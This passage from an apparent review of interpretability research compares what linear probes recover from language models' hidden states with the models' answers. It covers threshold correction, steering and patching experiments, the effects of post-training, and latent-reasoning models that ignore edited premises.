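The correction did more than even out how often the models gave each label. On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in ordinary English, it raised the two larger models' accuracy from 37% to 62–65% on the problems that a classifier based on word frequencies got wrong. But the correction adds the same numbers to every problem's scores, so it cannot fix a distortion that differs from problem to problem. Yan and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to this kind of distortion.

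Some of this lag came from scoring full strings. When the 9-billion-parameter model was scored on its logits for the labels alone, with no correction, it chose the right label 57.4% of the time, far more often than when it was scored on full strings. A researcher who looked only at full strings would have mistaken errors introduced by the scoring method for errors by the model.

### A maze task with little to find

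Villuri and colleagues also tested whether their method would find hidden information where there was none. They described an ant moving step by step across a grid, proposed a final position and asked the model whether it was right. Each false position was the true endpoint of a different path, so the position alone did not reveal that it was false. A probe given only the proposed position scored exactly 0.5.

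Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.54 for the margin and 0.58 for the probe, both close to the chance level of 0.5. There was almost no information about the correct answer to recover, and the probe, trained on the same kind of data as before, did not score highly without it. This is good evidence that the high score on the logic questions was not an artefact of the probing procedure.

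On paths of two or three moves, the AUC was 0.59 for the margin and 0.70 for the probe. Villuri and colleagues describe this as a small version of the logic result, but the proportions differ. The margin's advantage over chance (an AUC of 0.5) was 83% as large as the probe's on the logic questions, but only 43% as large on the short mazes, the task that best excluded superficial clues. The probe's signal was strongest in a middle layer, so the later layers may have lost the information before the readout.

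### Videos, counts and favourite numbers

Probing a middle layer always leaves this doubt. Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, removed it by probing the state from which the readout computes the first token of the answer. They gave video language models clips in which an action repeats between 1 and 20 times and asked the models to count the repetitions. The real clips showed exercises such as push-ups, and the synthetic ones showed simple changes such as a flashing disc. They trained a linear probe on 1,000 labelled clips to choose among the 20 counts. The table gives the average error, in repetitions.

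| Clips | Model | Error of the answer | Error of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 3.91 | 2.49 |
| Real | Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.88 | 3.05 |
| Synthetic | Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 7.75 | 0.62 |
| Synthetic | Qwen3-VL-8B | 7.77 | 0.59 |

The researchers kept all real clips from the same source video together in either the training or the test data. A probe trained on shuffled labels had an error of 6.57. Longer clips tend to contain more repetitions, but duration explained only part of the probe's success. After the researchers controlled for duration, the Cosmos probe's estimates still correlated at 0.71 with the true count, compared with 0.33 for the model's answers.

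The synthetic result looks more impressive but is harder to interpret. The models received about 16 frames from each four-second clip, so a clip with 20 repetitions has less than one frame per repetition, too few for anyone to count the repetitions one by one. Evenly spaced frames of a regular motion still form a pattern that depends on the number of cycles, and the probe may have learned to recognise these patterns. In that case, the probe could recover the count even though the model had not counted.

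The models' answers clustered around a few numbers. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared only the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL's answers clustered at "fifteen" and Cosmos's at "eighteen". They conclude that the failure lies in the output stage, because the model's readout is linear, like the probe, and acts on the same hidden state. The probe's success shows that some linear readout could do better, but a strong bias toward certain numbers could hide counts that are already present in the logits, as the bias toward "unknown" did in Yan and colleagues' puzzles. Correcting each number's score for this bias would show how much of the error comes from it and how much from a readout that does not extract the count at all.

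### When the written answer gives the verdict away

Hidden states may also seem to reveal errors that are obvious from the text. Villuri and colleagues let models write their own conclusions and used two large language models to judge whether the conclusions were correct. For the 4-billion-parameter model, a probe on the hidden states predicted these verdicts with an AUC of 0.82. A classifier using only ten features of the written answer, such as its length and format, reached 0.95, and adding the hidden states did not improve it. The written features predicted the verdicts so well because the models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions.

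The results also depended on how the researchers labelled the answers. When they counted any answer that shared enough keywords with the true conclusion as correct, 15.7% passed, while the strict judges accepted only 5.5%. With keyword labels, the probe's AUC was 0.86 even in tests of transfer to other data, but the ten visible features did slightly better, at 0.87. Keyword labels partly reflect how an answer looks, so a probe can predict them from its appearance.

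Orgad and colleagues' models also wrote freely, so the same concern applies to their probes, though it is probably less serious. A model that names the wrong capital usually writes a complete sentence, and the sentence's length and format should be poor predictors of whether the city is right. The same ten features would still be a useful baseline for their data.

The comparison between hidden states and visible text can also depend on which model reads the text. *Looped* models reuse the same layers several times, as Lam-Muir's network does, and *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether their hidden states predict errors early. Among replies that had not stated an answer within 48 tokens, a probe of the hidden states predicted with an AUC of 0.76 whether the eventual answer would be correct. Only 45 of these 412 answers were wrong, so the figure is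 imprecise. A language model fine-tuned for the task predicted correctness better from the visible text.

### Hidden information or a bad threshold

Orgad, Gekhman and their colleagues argue that models hold information that their outputs don't reveal. Villuri and colleagues reply that most of this "hidden knowledge" is already in the output scores, but a badly placed threshold keeps it out of the answers. Their best evidence is that the probe did little better than the margin on the logic questions. Its AUC was higher by 0.076 for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.010 for the one with 4 billion and 0.008 for the one with 8 billion.

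But a bad threshold cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because adding the same number to every score does not change K. It also does not change the AUCs that Orgad and colleagues compared.

A broader version of the threshold argument might still explain part of the gap. A model may score "BMW" higher than "Volvo Buses" whatever the question, because "BMW" is shorter and more common. If every answer has its own bias of this kind, the output scores could still contain the right information, as they did in Yan and colleagues' puzzles. Correcting the biases takes one number when the labels are YES and NO, and two numbers when there are three labels. An open question may have thousands of possible answers, each with its own bias, and 25 unlabelled examples are not enough to estimate them all. Adjusting for length and asking the model to judge each answer remove some of these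 biases, but Gekhman and colleagues' probe still outperformed both methods.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their main claims suggest. For logic questions with two fixed answers, the output scores contain nearly everything the probe finds, at least in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. For factual questions with open answers, the probe finds clearly more than the output scores tested so far contain, but nobody has yet given both methods the same labelled data on these questions.

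These results also differ in how much they show about reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues, like Sok and colleagues, asked for facts that a model may have stored during training. A gap between the model's hidden states and its answers to such questions shows that it has trouble retrieving something, but doesn't show that it worked out a conclusion without expressing it. The logic questions used by Villuri and colleagues and by Yan and colleagues test reasoning more directly, as do Orgad and colleagues' mathematics problems. Counting repetitions in video mainly tests perception. All the probes in these studies ran on models with at most 9 billion parameters.

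### Recall in the largest models

Companies rarely let outsiders see the hidden states of their largest models, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for unexpressed knowledge through behaviour alone. They tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They say a model has *encoded* a fact if the model can supply the fact after reading the text that precedes it in the article. The model *knows* the fact if it can also answer four separate questions about it, two of which ask in the reverse direction. For example, a forward question might ask where Oasis played their first concert, and a reverse question might ask which band played its first concert at the Boardwalk club.

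GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first. With reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. Reverse questions were harder to answer, but the models picked the right answer from a list just as often in either direction. The smaller models that Gekhman and colleagues studied showed a similar difference between recognising an answer and producing it.

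The size of the gap partly reflects the definitions. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but it counts as knowing the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model that failed each question independently 7–10% of the time would miss at least one question on 25–34% of facts. The failures actually cluster on reverse questions and obscure facts, so the failure rate per question may be higher, but the models may still answer most questions correctly.

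Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may bring out a fact that seems accessible only from inside a model. This suggestion fits the effect of the worked examples on Qwen3-0.6B. It also means that calling a fact "hidden" describes only the model's answers to one particular set of prompts.

### What a model can put into words

What a probe recovers may differ from what the model itself could report. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, looked for the part of Claude's hidden states that it can put into words. They measured how a small change in the hidden state at a given layer affects the last hidden states at the same and later positions, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. This gives a table of numbers J for each layer. Leaving out a rescaling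 step, the score of every word is then

scores = U · (J · h)

where h is the hidden state and U is the unembedding matrix. A word scores high if hidden states like this one tend to make the model use the word, now or later. Anthropic describes these words as things that Claude could talk about if someone asked, whether or not it is about to mention them.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then named it. The researchers split each item's vector into a reportable part, with only 6–7% of its variance, and a remainder. Before Claude named the item, they replaced one of these parts with the same part of another item's vector, using changes of equal size. Replacing the reportable part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. A probe that can use the whole hidden state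 may therefore succeed mainly on information that hardly affects what the model reports.

This result partly follows from the method, which selects directions by their effect on the output. Questions with an unspoken intermediate step are a better test. Claude answered 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, without naming the spider. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6. Across 90 such questions, replacing the reportable part of the intermediate result changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases, and replacing the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the remainder from influencing the reportable part. Claude therefore seemed to rely on the reportable part for this kind of reasoning.

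Other tasks did not depend on the reportable part. Claude could continue a passage and break the lines at the right width, which requires some record of how long the lines are. Yet no numbers appeared in the reportable part, and changing any counts in the forties there to counts in the sixties did not affect where the lines broke. When Claude was asked how many characters a line had, numbers did appear there, and the same change moved its answer from 46 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern across 11 passages.

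## Interventions that try to make hidden information drive the answer

If a probe recovers "Harlow" while the model answers "Dunn", an obvious next step is to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes too. This experiment gives stronger evidence than the probe's correlation because, if a researcher changes only one part of the hidden state, any change in the answer must come from that edit.

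### What each kind of change can establish

A steering experiment could subtract the average state for Dunn questions from the average for Harlow questions and add the difference to the model's state. If the answer switched to Harlow, this would show that the later layers can respond to this direction, but not that the model had such a signal of its own. A large push can also move the state far outside its usual range, where many directions would change the answer. The experiment therefore needs a control that adds random directions of the same length.

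Activation patching copies a state that a network computed in another run or at another checkpoint, so it doesn't need a constructed direction. It shows which positions contain the difference between the two runs at a given layer, but not which computation produced that difference, because the copied state contains everything its position has gathered in earlier layers.

Stitching joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another. Without an adapter, this makes sense only if both models derive from the same model, because the upper layers need activations in a format similar to the one they were trained on. Stitching shows which layers' weights are enough to carry a difference in behaviour from one model to the other. Stitching at a layer amounts to patching every position there, so the results of the two methods are not independent.

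Failed steering is hard to interpret because adding a direction to the hidden state can leave the answer unchanged even when a probe using that direction reads the information perfectly. Suppose s is +1 for valid conclusions and −1 for invalid ones, n is noise, and the hidden state is h = (s + n, n). A probe with weights (1, −1) cancels the noise and recovers s exactly. If the rest of the network adds the two coordinates, the margin is s + 2n, so the answer depends on s. But adding the probe's direction raises one coordinate as much as it lowers the other, leaving the margin unchanged. Adding the difference between the class averages, which points along (1, 0), does change the margin. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a range of directions between these two types in three families of language models, and found that the best direction for probing a concept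 differed from the best one for steering it.

### Texts that models rank backwards

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used probes and all three kinds of intervention to study post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Laubrock compared six open base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries, all in German. The margin was the log-probability of "KI" (AI) minus that of "Mensch" (human), averaged over both orders of the options.

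The study measures how well a score separates the two groups with d′ ("d prime"), which comes from psychology:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If both groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, d′ is the difference between their averages, measured in standard deviations. An AUC of 0.92 gives a d′ of 2, guessing gives 0, and an AUC of 0.24 gives −1. A negative d′ means human texts tend to get more AI-like scores than AI texts.

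The table gives the median d′ of the probes and the d′ of four models' answers before and after post-training.

| Texts | Probes | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 1.35 | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.23 → −0.70 |
| Newspaper | 2.66 | −0.02 → 0.07 | −0.36 → −1.01 | −0.14 → −0.45 | 0.07 → −0.07 |
| Textbooks | 3.70 | 1.64 → 0.68 | 0.55 → −0.02 | −0.12 → −0.44 | 0.43 → −0.04 |

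The probes separated the texts well, but so did classifiers that used only word frequencies. Those classifiers reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats and an AUC of at least 0.99 on the other texts. The probes therefore don't show any special insight into authorship. The texts contained easily accessible information that the models' answers did not reflect.

Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average change across the six model families was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. For a model that starts at chance, a change of this size would lower the AUC from 0.50 to about 0.41. The decline was close to zero in two families, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease with all three of Laubrock's prompt wordings.

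### Why a threshold cannot explain a backward ranking

In 23 of the 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. A misplaced threshold can produce this pattern, and it was the main fault in Villuri and colleagues' smallest model. But moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the margins, so it can't bring the AUC below 0.5. Misplaced thresholds therefore don't explain every case in which probes are more accurate than the model's answers.

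Laubrock also tried to shift the threshold by telling the models that 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. With the higher figure, the models answered "AI" more readily in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, they gave nearly every text the same answer with either figure. d′ changed by only 0.14 on average and in no consistent direction, so the threshold and the ranking behaved largely as separate properties.

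In the Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, a probe trained on the newspaper segments also ranked the chats backwards, so a model's backward ranking need not mean that it has a signal for AI authorship and reads it with the wrong sign. A feature that marks AI texts in one genre can mark human texts in another, so a model that applies one rule everywhere will do well on some texts and worse than chance on others. On the chats, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but in these messages the students had used more long words and adjectives than the AI had.

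Steering couldn't explain why the ranking was backward. In six of 17 tests, pushing the state at the answer position towards "AI" made the model more likely to answer "human", and did so more than control directions. Laubrock points out that this result follows from the backward ranking if the answer depends roughly linearly on that state, because the steering direction was the average difference between AI and human texts at that position.

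### Where post-training changed the models

The developers of OLMo 2 and Apertus released checkpoints after each stage of post-training. On the textbook summaries, nearly all of the decline occurred during supervised fine-tuning. Laubrock then combined layers from the base and fine-tuned checkpoints. When the first 8 of Apertus's 32 layers came from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, d′ was 0.59, at least as good as the base model's 0.43. With the first 8 layers from the fine-tuned model and the rest from the base model, d′ was −0.50. If fine-tuning had changed only the last steps before the answer, the upper layers would have decided the result instead of the first 8.

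The second figure is well below the fine-tuned model's −0.04, so the hybrid did worse than either parent model. On a control task about facts, the hybrids performed similarly to their parents, but those judgments were far from chance and therefore harder to disturb. The experiment shows that the early layers' weights can produce the decline in another network, but not that the decline arises entirely within those layers.

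Patching showed where in the prompt the difference between the base and fine-tuned models lay. At layer 16, replacing the fine-tuned Apertus's states for the summary with the base model's had almost no effect (−0.11), but replacing its states for the question and answer cue that followed raised d′ to 0.41, almost the base model's level. The pattern was the same in OLMo 2. In lower layers, the summary states carried part of the difference in Apertus but none in OLMo 2.

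Halfway through both networks, the difference lay in what information the later positions had taken from the text. The probe results are consistent with this. A probe trained on one version of a model worked almost as well on the other version at the text positions, but at the position where the model answers, its d′ fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper layers.

### Negated statements that post-training repaired

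The German texts are confidential or under copyright, so nobody else can repeat those tests. Laubrock therefore added a task with public data, in which models judged negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." At the answer position, probes separated true from false statements perfectly in all six base models. The table gives d′ for the models' answers, where the highest possible value was 4.54.

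| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |

The Gemma base models gave "True" and "False" little probability, so their scores are less reliable. In OLMo 2 and Apertus before fine-tuning, a probe trained on simple statements ranked false negated statements above true ones. It apparently detected whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the "not". After fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the negated statements correctly.

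Fine-tuning repaired the two models differently. In OLMo 2, copying the fine-tuned model's states for the words of the statement into layer 12 of the base model produced 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represented a negated statement, and the base model's later layers could use the new representation. In Apertus, copying those states never produced more than 23% of the improvement, while copying the layer 10 states at positions after the statement produced 96%. A probe at the answer position scored perfectly on both base models and could not have revealed this difference.

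### What 2,000 labelled examples did

To test whether the training data determine how a model reads a question, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations. In some runs, the data also contained about 2,000 judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a German news text, with either correct or random labels. The table shows the d′ of the answers, averaged over three runs.

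| Test texts | Conversations only | With correct labels | With random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts like the training news | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Training on correct labels improved the answers even on texts from other AI models and another genre, but it made the ranking of the chats worse than chance. Laubrock could predict this result for individual chats using a probe that had learned to recognise AI news in the *base* model. The probe also ranked the chats backwards, and its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, compared with 0.04 for random labels. Classifiers that counted words or letter sequences in the same news predicted the answers less well (0.32 and 0.43). The correct labels had apparently connected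 the answer to a distinction that the base model already made, even where that distinction was misleading.

This doesn't explain why the official post-training made authorship judgments worse. The conversation-only run used about 2% of the official data and did not reproduce the decline. Laubrock searched the official data and found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false but none to judge authorship. That fits the idea that post-training helps where it supplies valid examples, but the two tasks differ in many other ways.

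### Medical hazards that a model did not flag

Laubrock's models improved when training changed their weights. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tried to correct errors without retraining the model. They used 400 short medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard that needed action. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the hazards (45.1%), but a probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%.

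They tested four methods:

- **Concept steering.** This used another model, Steerling-8B, which passes its calculations through 33,732 labelled medical concepts. Basu and colleagues set the concepts most related to the hazard to chosen values.
- **Feature steering.** A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, re-described Qwen's hidden states as combinations of 16,384 features. Of these, 3,695 were associated with hazards, and the researchers fixed the top 20 at the average level found in cases that Qwen had flagged.
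- **Logit lens and patching.** The researchers applied the readout to every layer to look for words such as "emergency", which never came near the top of the ranking. They then added the average difference between flagged and missed hazards to the state at layer 22. (They call this activation patching, although it is a form of steering.)
- **Probing and steering.** They added the same kind of difference at layer 23, where the probe had done best.

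| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
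| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The best result left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The effect was probably more than noise, since a random direction at half that strength did more harm than good. But the counts exclude harmless cases, which a push towards "hazard" could turn into false alarms.

### The 53-point gap

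Basu and colleagues subtract the model's detection rate (45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%) and report a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its output. These measures are on different scales. The AUROC depends only on how the probe ranks the cases, and guessing gives 50%. The detection rate is the share of hazards flagged at one threshold, and a model that flagged every case would reach 100%. Accuracy allows a fairer comparison. The probe was right on 96% of the cases and the model on 70%, a gap of 26 points.

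Even that gap is hard to attribute to hidden medical knowledge. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A rule that called every physician-written case hazardous and every real message harmless would be right 80% of the time, more often than the model, without any medical knowledge. The probe already had an AUROC of 96% at layer 0, which also suggests that much of its success came from the wording. Testing the probe separately on each source would show how much of its success remains when it can't rely on differences between the sources.

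The detection rate is also unreliable, because the program that scored the replies searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better list of phrases, the model's detection rate rose to 72.9%, so at least 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed had been detected. Basu and colleagues argue that this affects steered and unsteered replies equally. But a method can't correct an error the model didn't make, and a steered reply that only switched to a listed phrase would count as a correction.

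The feature steering changed no replies, even with random features. The researchers suggest that later layers cancelled the change. The edit may also have been too weak or may not have worked as intended. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing the edit on a behaviour it should change.

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. None of 29 ways of steering the model improved accuracy on 1,273 questions, although the same code did change how often it refused requests. Deleting the direction associated with these errors lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while deleting random directions did not. The model apparently needed that direction to answer questions in general.

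However, the probe in Liu's study distinguished these errors from other wrong answers with only 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common type. A direction that indicates an error also doesn't identify the correct option, so adding the same vector to every question can't easily correct the answers when the right option is A on one question and C on the next.

### Replacing the model's prediction with the probe's

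Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, used a different edit for each question. They trained one probe to predict the correct option from a hidden state and another to predict the option that the model would choose. For a single option, call their scores k (for "knowledge") and p (for "prediction"), and let w be the weights of the prediction probe. The edit is

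h′ = h + (k − p) · w / |w|²

The prediction probe's score on the new state is exactly k. With several options, the method makes all the scores match at once while changing the state as little as possible. The table shows accuracy when the researchers edited six layers.

| Test | Model | Original | Edited | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8k) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
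| Mathematics (GSM8k) | Llama 3.1 8B | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Stereotypes about age (BBQ) | Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Stereotypes about age (BBQ) | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% |

On misconceptions, the edit closed 86% of the gap for Llama but only a quarter for Qwen. Steering with fixed vectors raised Llama to 62.3%, so adapting the edit to each question mattered.

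For mathematics, the probe beat the models by only about 2 to 4 points, so there was little to recover. Yet Qwen solved 91.6% of the problems when it could write its answer freely, compared with 47.8% when it had to choose an option. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from the model doing too little computation, not from failing to use information already in the hidden states that the probe read.

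The edit makes the model follow the probe, so the edited answers can be no more trustworthy than the probe. In the stereotype tests, the correct response to about half the questions was that the text didn't contain the answer. Llama chose this option in 13–27% of cases and the probe in 38–51%. The probe may have learned from its labels to favour it. Probes trained on one test often helped little on another. For example, probes from the misconceptions test raised the model's agreement with the probe on the age questions by 5.7 points. Some transfers between similar tests did work.

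### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can do much more than fix how the model reads out information it already has. If a model passes a test after a little fine-tuning, the training may have revealed an ability that was already there or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that accuracy can rise in either case, so a rise doesn't show which one happened.

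*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) proposes fine-tuning only a random fraction of a model's parameters and measuring how much of the effect of full fine-tuning remains. The idea is that a behaviour already hidden in a model should need less change to bring out. Because some behaviours are easy to learn from scratch and some models learn anything quickly, the method repeats the measurement on similar models that supposedly lack the behaviour and on other behaviours that no one suspects the model of hiding. The reliability of the conclusion depends on the quality of these comparisons.

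In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) use one experiment to separate what a model learns in fine-tuning from what it already knew. They give each continent an arbitrary animal, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia, and fine-tune a model to answer "crab" for Paris and "zebra" for Tokyo. They present these in the prompts as facts from an invented novel and never mention continents. They then ask about Munich, which was not in the fine-tuning data. The model can't have known about the crab beforehand, so it must have learned that from fine-tuning. But the fine-tuning data doesn't link Munich to Paris, so a correct answer has to draw on what the model learned earlier.

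They repeated this with 70 relations and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well a linear probe could recover the original answers, such as the continents, from the models' hidden states. Models generalised better to new items for relations whose answers the probe recovered better, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers accounted for how well the model could state the original facts, how often the items appeared in pretraining text, and the number of items and answers.

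A model could therefore state a set of facts correctly and still fail to build on them. The fine-tuned models' mistakes also tended to match the probe's answers. When a fine-tuned model wrongly gave Munich the zebra, for example, the corresponding continent, Asia, was more often among the probe's top answers for Munich than among the original model's. This is good evidence that accessible structure predicts what fine-tuning can build on, though the researchers did not change the accessibility to see whether generalisation changed too.

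### What success and failure allow one to infer

A repair that works may have supplied some of the answer itself, and repairs differ in how much they could supply. A corrected threshold supplies almost nothing, and the edited inputs to the image generators mostly strengthened the existing prompt. But the method of Park, Pyun and Jo passes on the output of a probe with thousands of weights trained on correct answers, and fine-tuning can adjust billions of weights. Success with either of these two methods shows that the network can use the signal or learn to use it, but showing that the information was already there requires suitable held-out items and controls.

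An intervention can also correct a model's output when the model contains no hidden answer. Steering Pythia-1.4B towards the right task worked well at a checkpoint where a probe could seldom find that task in the hidden states. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes vectors that made models perform a task with more than 90% accuracy, although the models' own readout could extract nothing coherent from the vectors. The vectors seem to work as instructions for computing an answer, not as the answer itself.

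A failed repair is evidence against the specific direction, layer and strength the researchers tried. It is evidence that the network cannot use the information only when three conditions hold: the probe's success has no simpler explanation, the errors are real, and the same procedure works on another behaviour. The clinical study meets none of them. Liu's study meets the last, but its probe found so little that the failure of steering is unsurprising. Even if a repair failed convincingly, retraining might still make the network use the information. In Laubrock's experiment, training on a few thousand labelled examples made the answers depend on a distinction that the base model's answers had not used, although this made the answers on the chats worse.

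## Correct answers that do not rest on the expected computation

In most of the disagreements so far, a probe found information that the answers did not show. A network can also answer correctly without doing the expected computation. For example, a model might name Harlow only because nearly everyone in Ann's town works there. An ordinary test score can't show this, so researchers change the facts, the hidden states or the task, and check whether the answers change as they should.

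### Models that stopped following the facts

Jin and colleagues studied models that reason in hidden states instead of words. Such a model takes its last hidden state, which they call a latent state, as its next input, whereas an ordinary language model takes the word it has just written. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on logic puzzles. A simplified puzzle might state that "Every wug is a dax" and "Every dax is a fep", then ask whether a wug is a fep or a zorp. The real puzzles take three to six steps.

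For each puzzle, they tried to change one sentence so that the other option became correct, for example to "Every dax is a zorp". A search program followed all the links and confirmed that the old answer was now out of reach and the new one was not. This worked for 405 of 500 test puzzles. In the other 95, a second path still led to the old answer. They then measured

responsiveness = P(new answer on the edited puzzle | correct answer on the original)

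A model that follows the chain should score close to 1, and one that ignores the edit scores 0. The table shows each version of GPT-2 at the checkpoint with the best validation score.

| How the model reasons | Accuracy | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| It writes every step in words | 75.6% | 72.5% |
| It answers at once | 80.2% | 0.3% |
| It uses latent states (a method called COCONUT) | 96.5% | 16.6% |

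The model that answered immediately was right four times out of five, but it almost never changed its answer to match an edit. The unedited sentences must therefore reveal much of the answer, although it is unclear how.

COCONUT training starts with every step in words and replaces one more step with a latent state every five epochs. Between epochs 11 and 20, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 90.6% while responsiveness fell from 69.5% to 28.3%. The largest drop in responsiveness came between epochs 15 and 16, when a latent state replaced the third step, and it came at the same point in two repeat runs. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters also became more accurate and less responsive. Another method, CODI, uses six latent states from the start, and GPT-2 trained this way was never responsive (3.8% at its best checkpoint). Testing only the finished models would have shown low responsiveness with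 both methods, but not that COCONUT's had been higher earlier in training.

Editing a puzzle did not by itself make the models fail. On 345 of the puzzles, Jin and colleagues also made an edit that left the answer unchanged. Between epochs 15 and 48, COCONUT's accuracy on these rose from 79.4% to 96.8%, while its accuracy on the edits that changed the answer fell from 62.6% to 20.9%. A model that ignored all edits would show the same pattern. The edited puzzles may also differ from the training puzzles in some way that makes them harder, even though they obey the same rules.

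### Replacing every latent state

To find out what the latent states contributed, Jin and colleagues replaced all of them with random vectors of the same length and left the question unchanged. They ran this test on the puzzles and on two versions of the same school maths problems, one with two answer options and one in which the model had to write the number. The table shows how often the answer changed.

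| Task | First checkpoint tested | Last checkpoint tested |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with two options | 13.9% | 0.0% |
| Maths with two options | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Maths with a free answer | 64.1% | 87.4% |

The model came to depend less on its latent states when it chose between two options, and more when it had to produce a number. Later checkpoints have more latent states (six instead of two for maths), so each replacement removed more of the reasoning. This may partly explain the increased dependence on numerical answers, but it makes the decrease on two-option tasks more striking. Replacing the states with ones from a different maths question produced the same two trends.

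When a problem offers two options, a model may be able to rule one out without doing the whole calculation. COCONUT scored higher than the model that wrote out its steps on the two-option maths problems (86.8% against 82.8%) but lower on the free-answer version (35.6% against 44.6%). It therefore did better on the version in which its latent states mattered less. The comparison involves separately trained models with different starting points, so the answer format may not be the only cause.

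A further test suggests that the latent states never contributed much to the model's answers on the puzzles. Jin and colleagues swapped latent states between the original and the edited version of each puzzle at epochs 15, 16 and 48. This changed 2 of 2,430 answers, whether they swapped the first two states or all of them. At epoch 15 the model still followed about two-thirds of the edits, so it probably used the steps that it still wrote in words to do this.

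### Putting the missing target back

That would also explain why responsiveness fell sharply when the written steps disappeared. Jin and colleagues tested the timing by delaying the third step's replacement by six epochs. Responsiveness stayed at 64–69% during the delay and dropped to 44% in the first epoch after the replacement.

When a latent state replaces a written reasoning step, the network no longer has that step's words to predict, so training shapes the state only through its effect on later words. Jin and colleagues therefore gave each latent state its own training target, the first token of the concept that the missing step would have reached. At the end of training, responsiveness was about 30%, compared with 10% for a standard run, and accuracy was 96%, compared with 90%.

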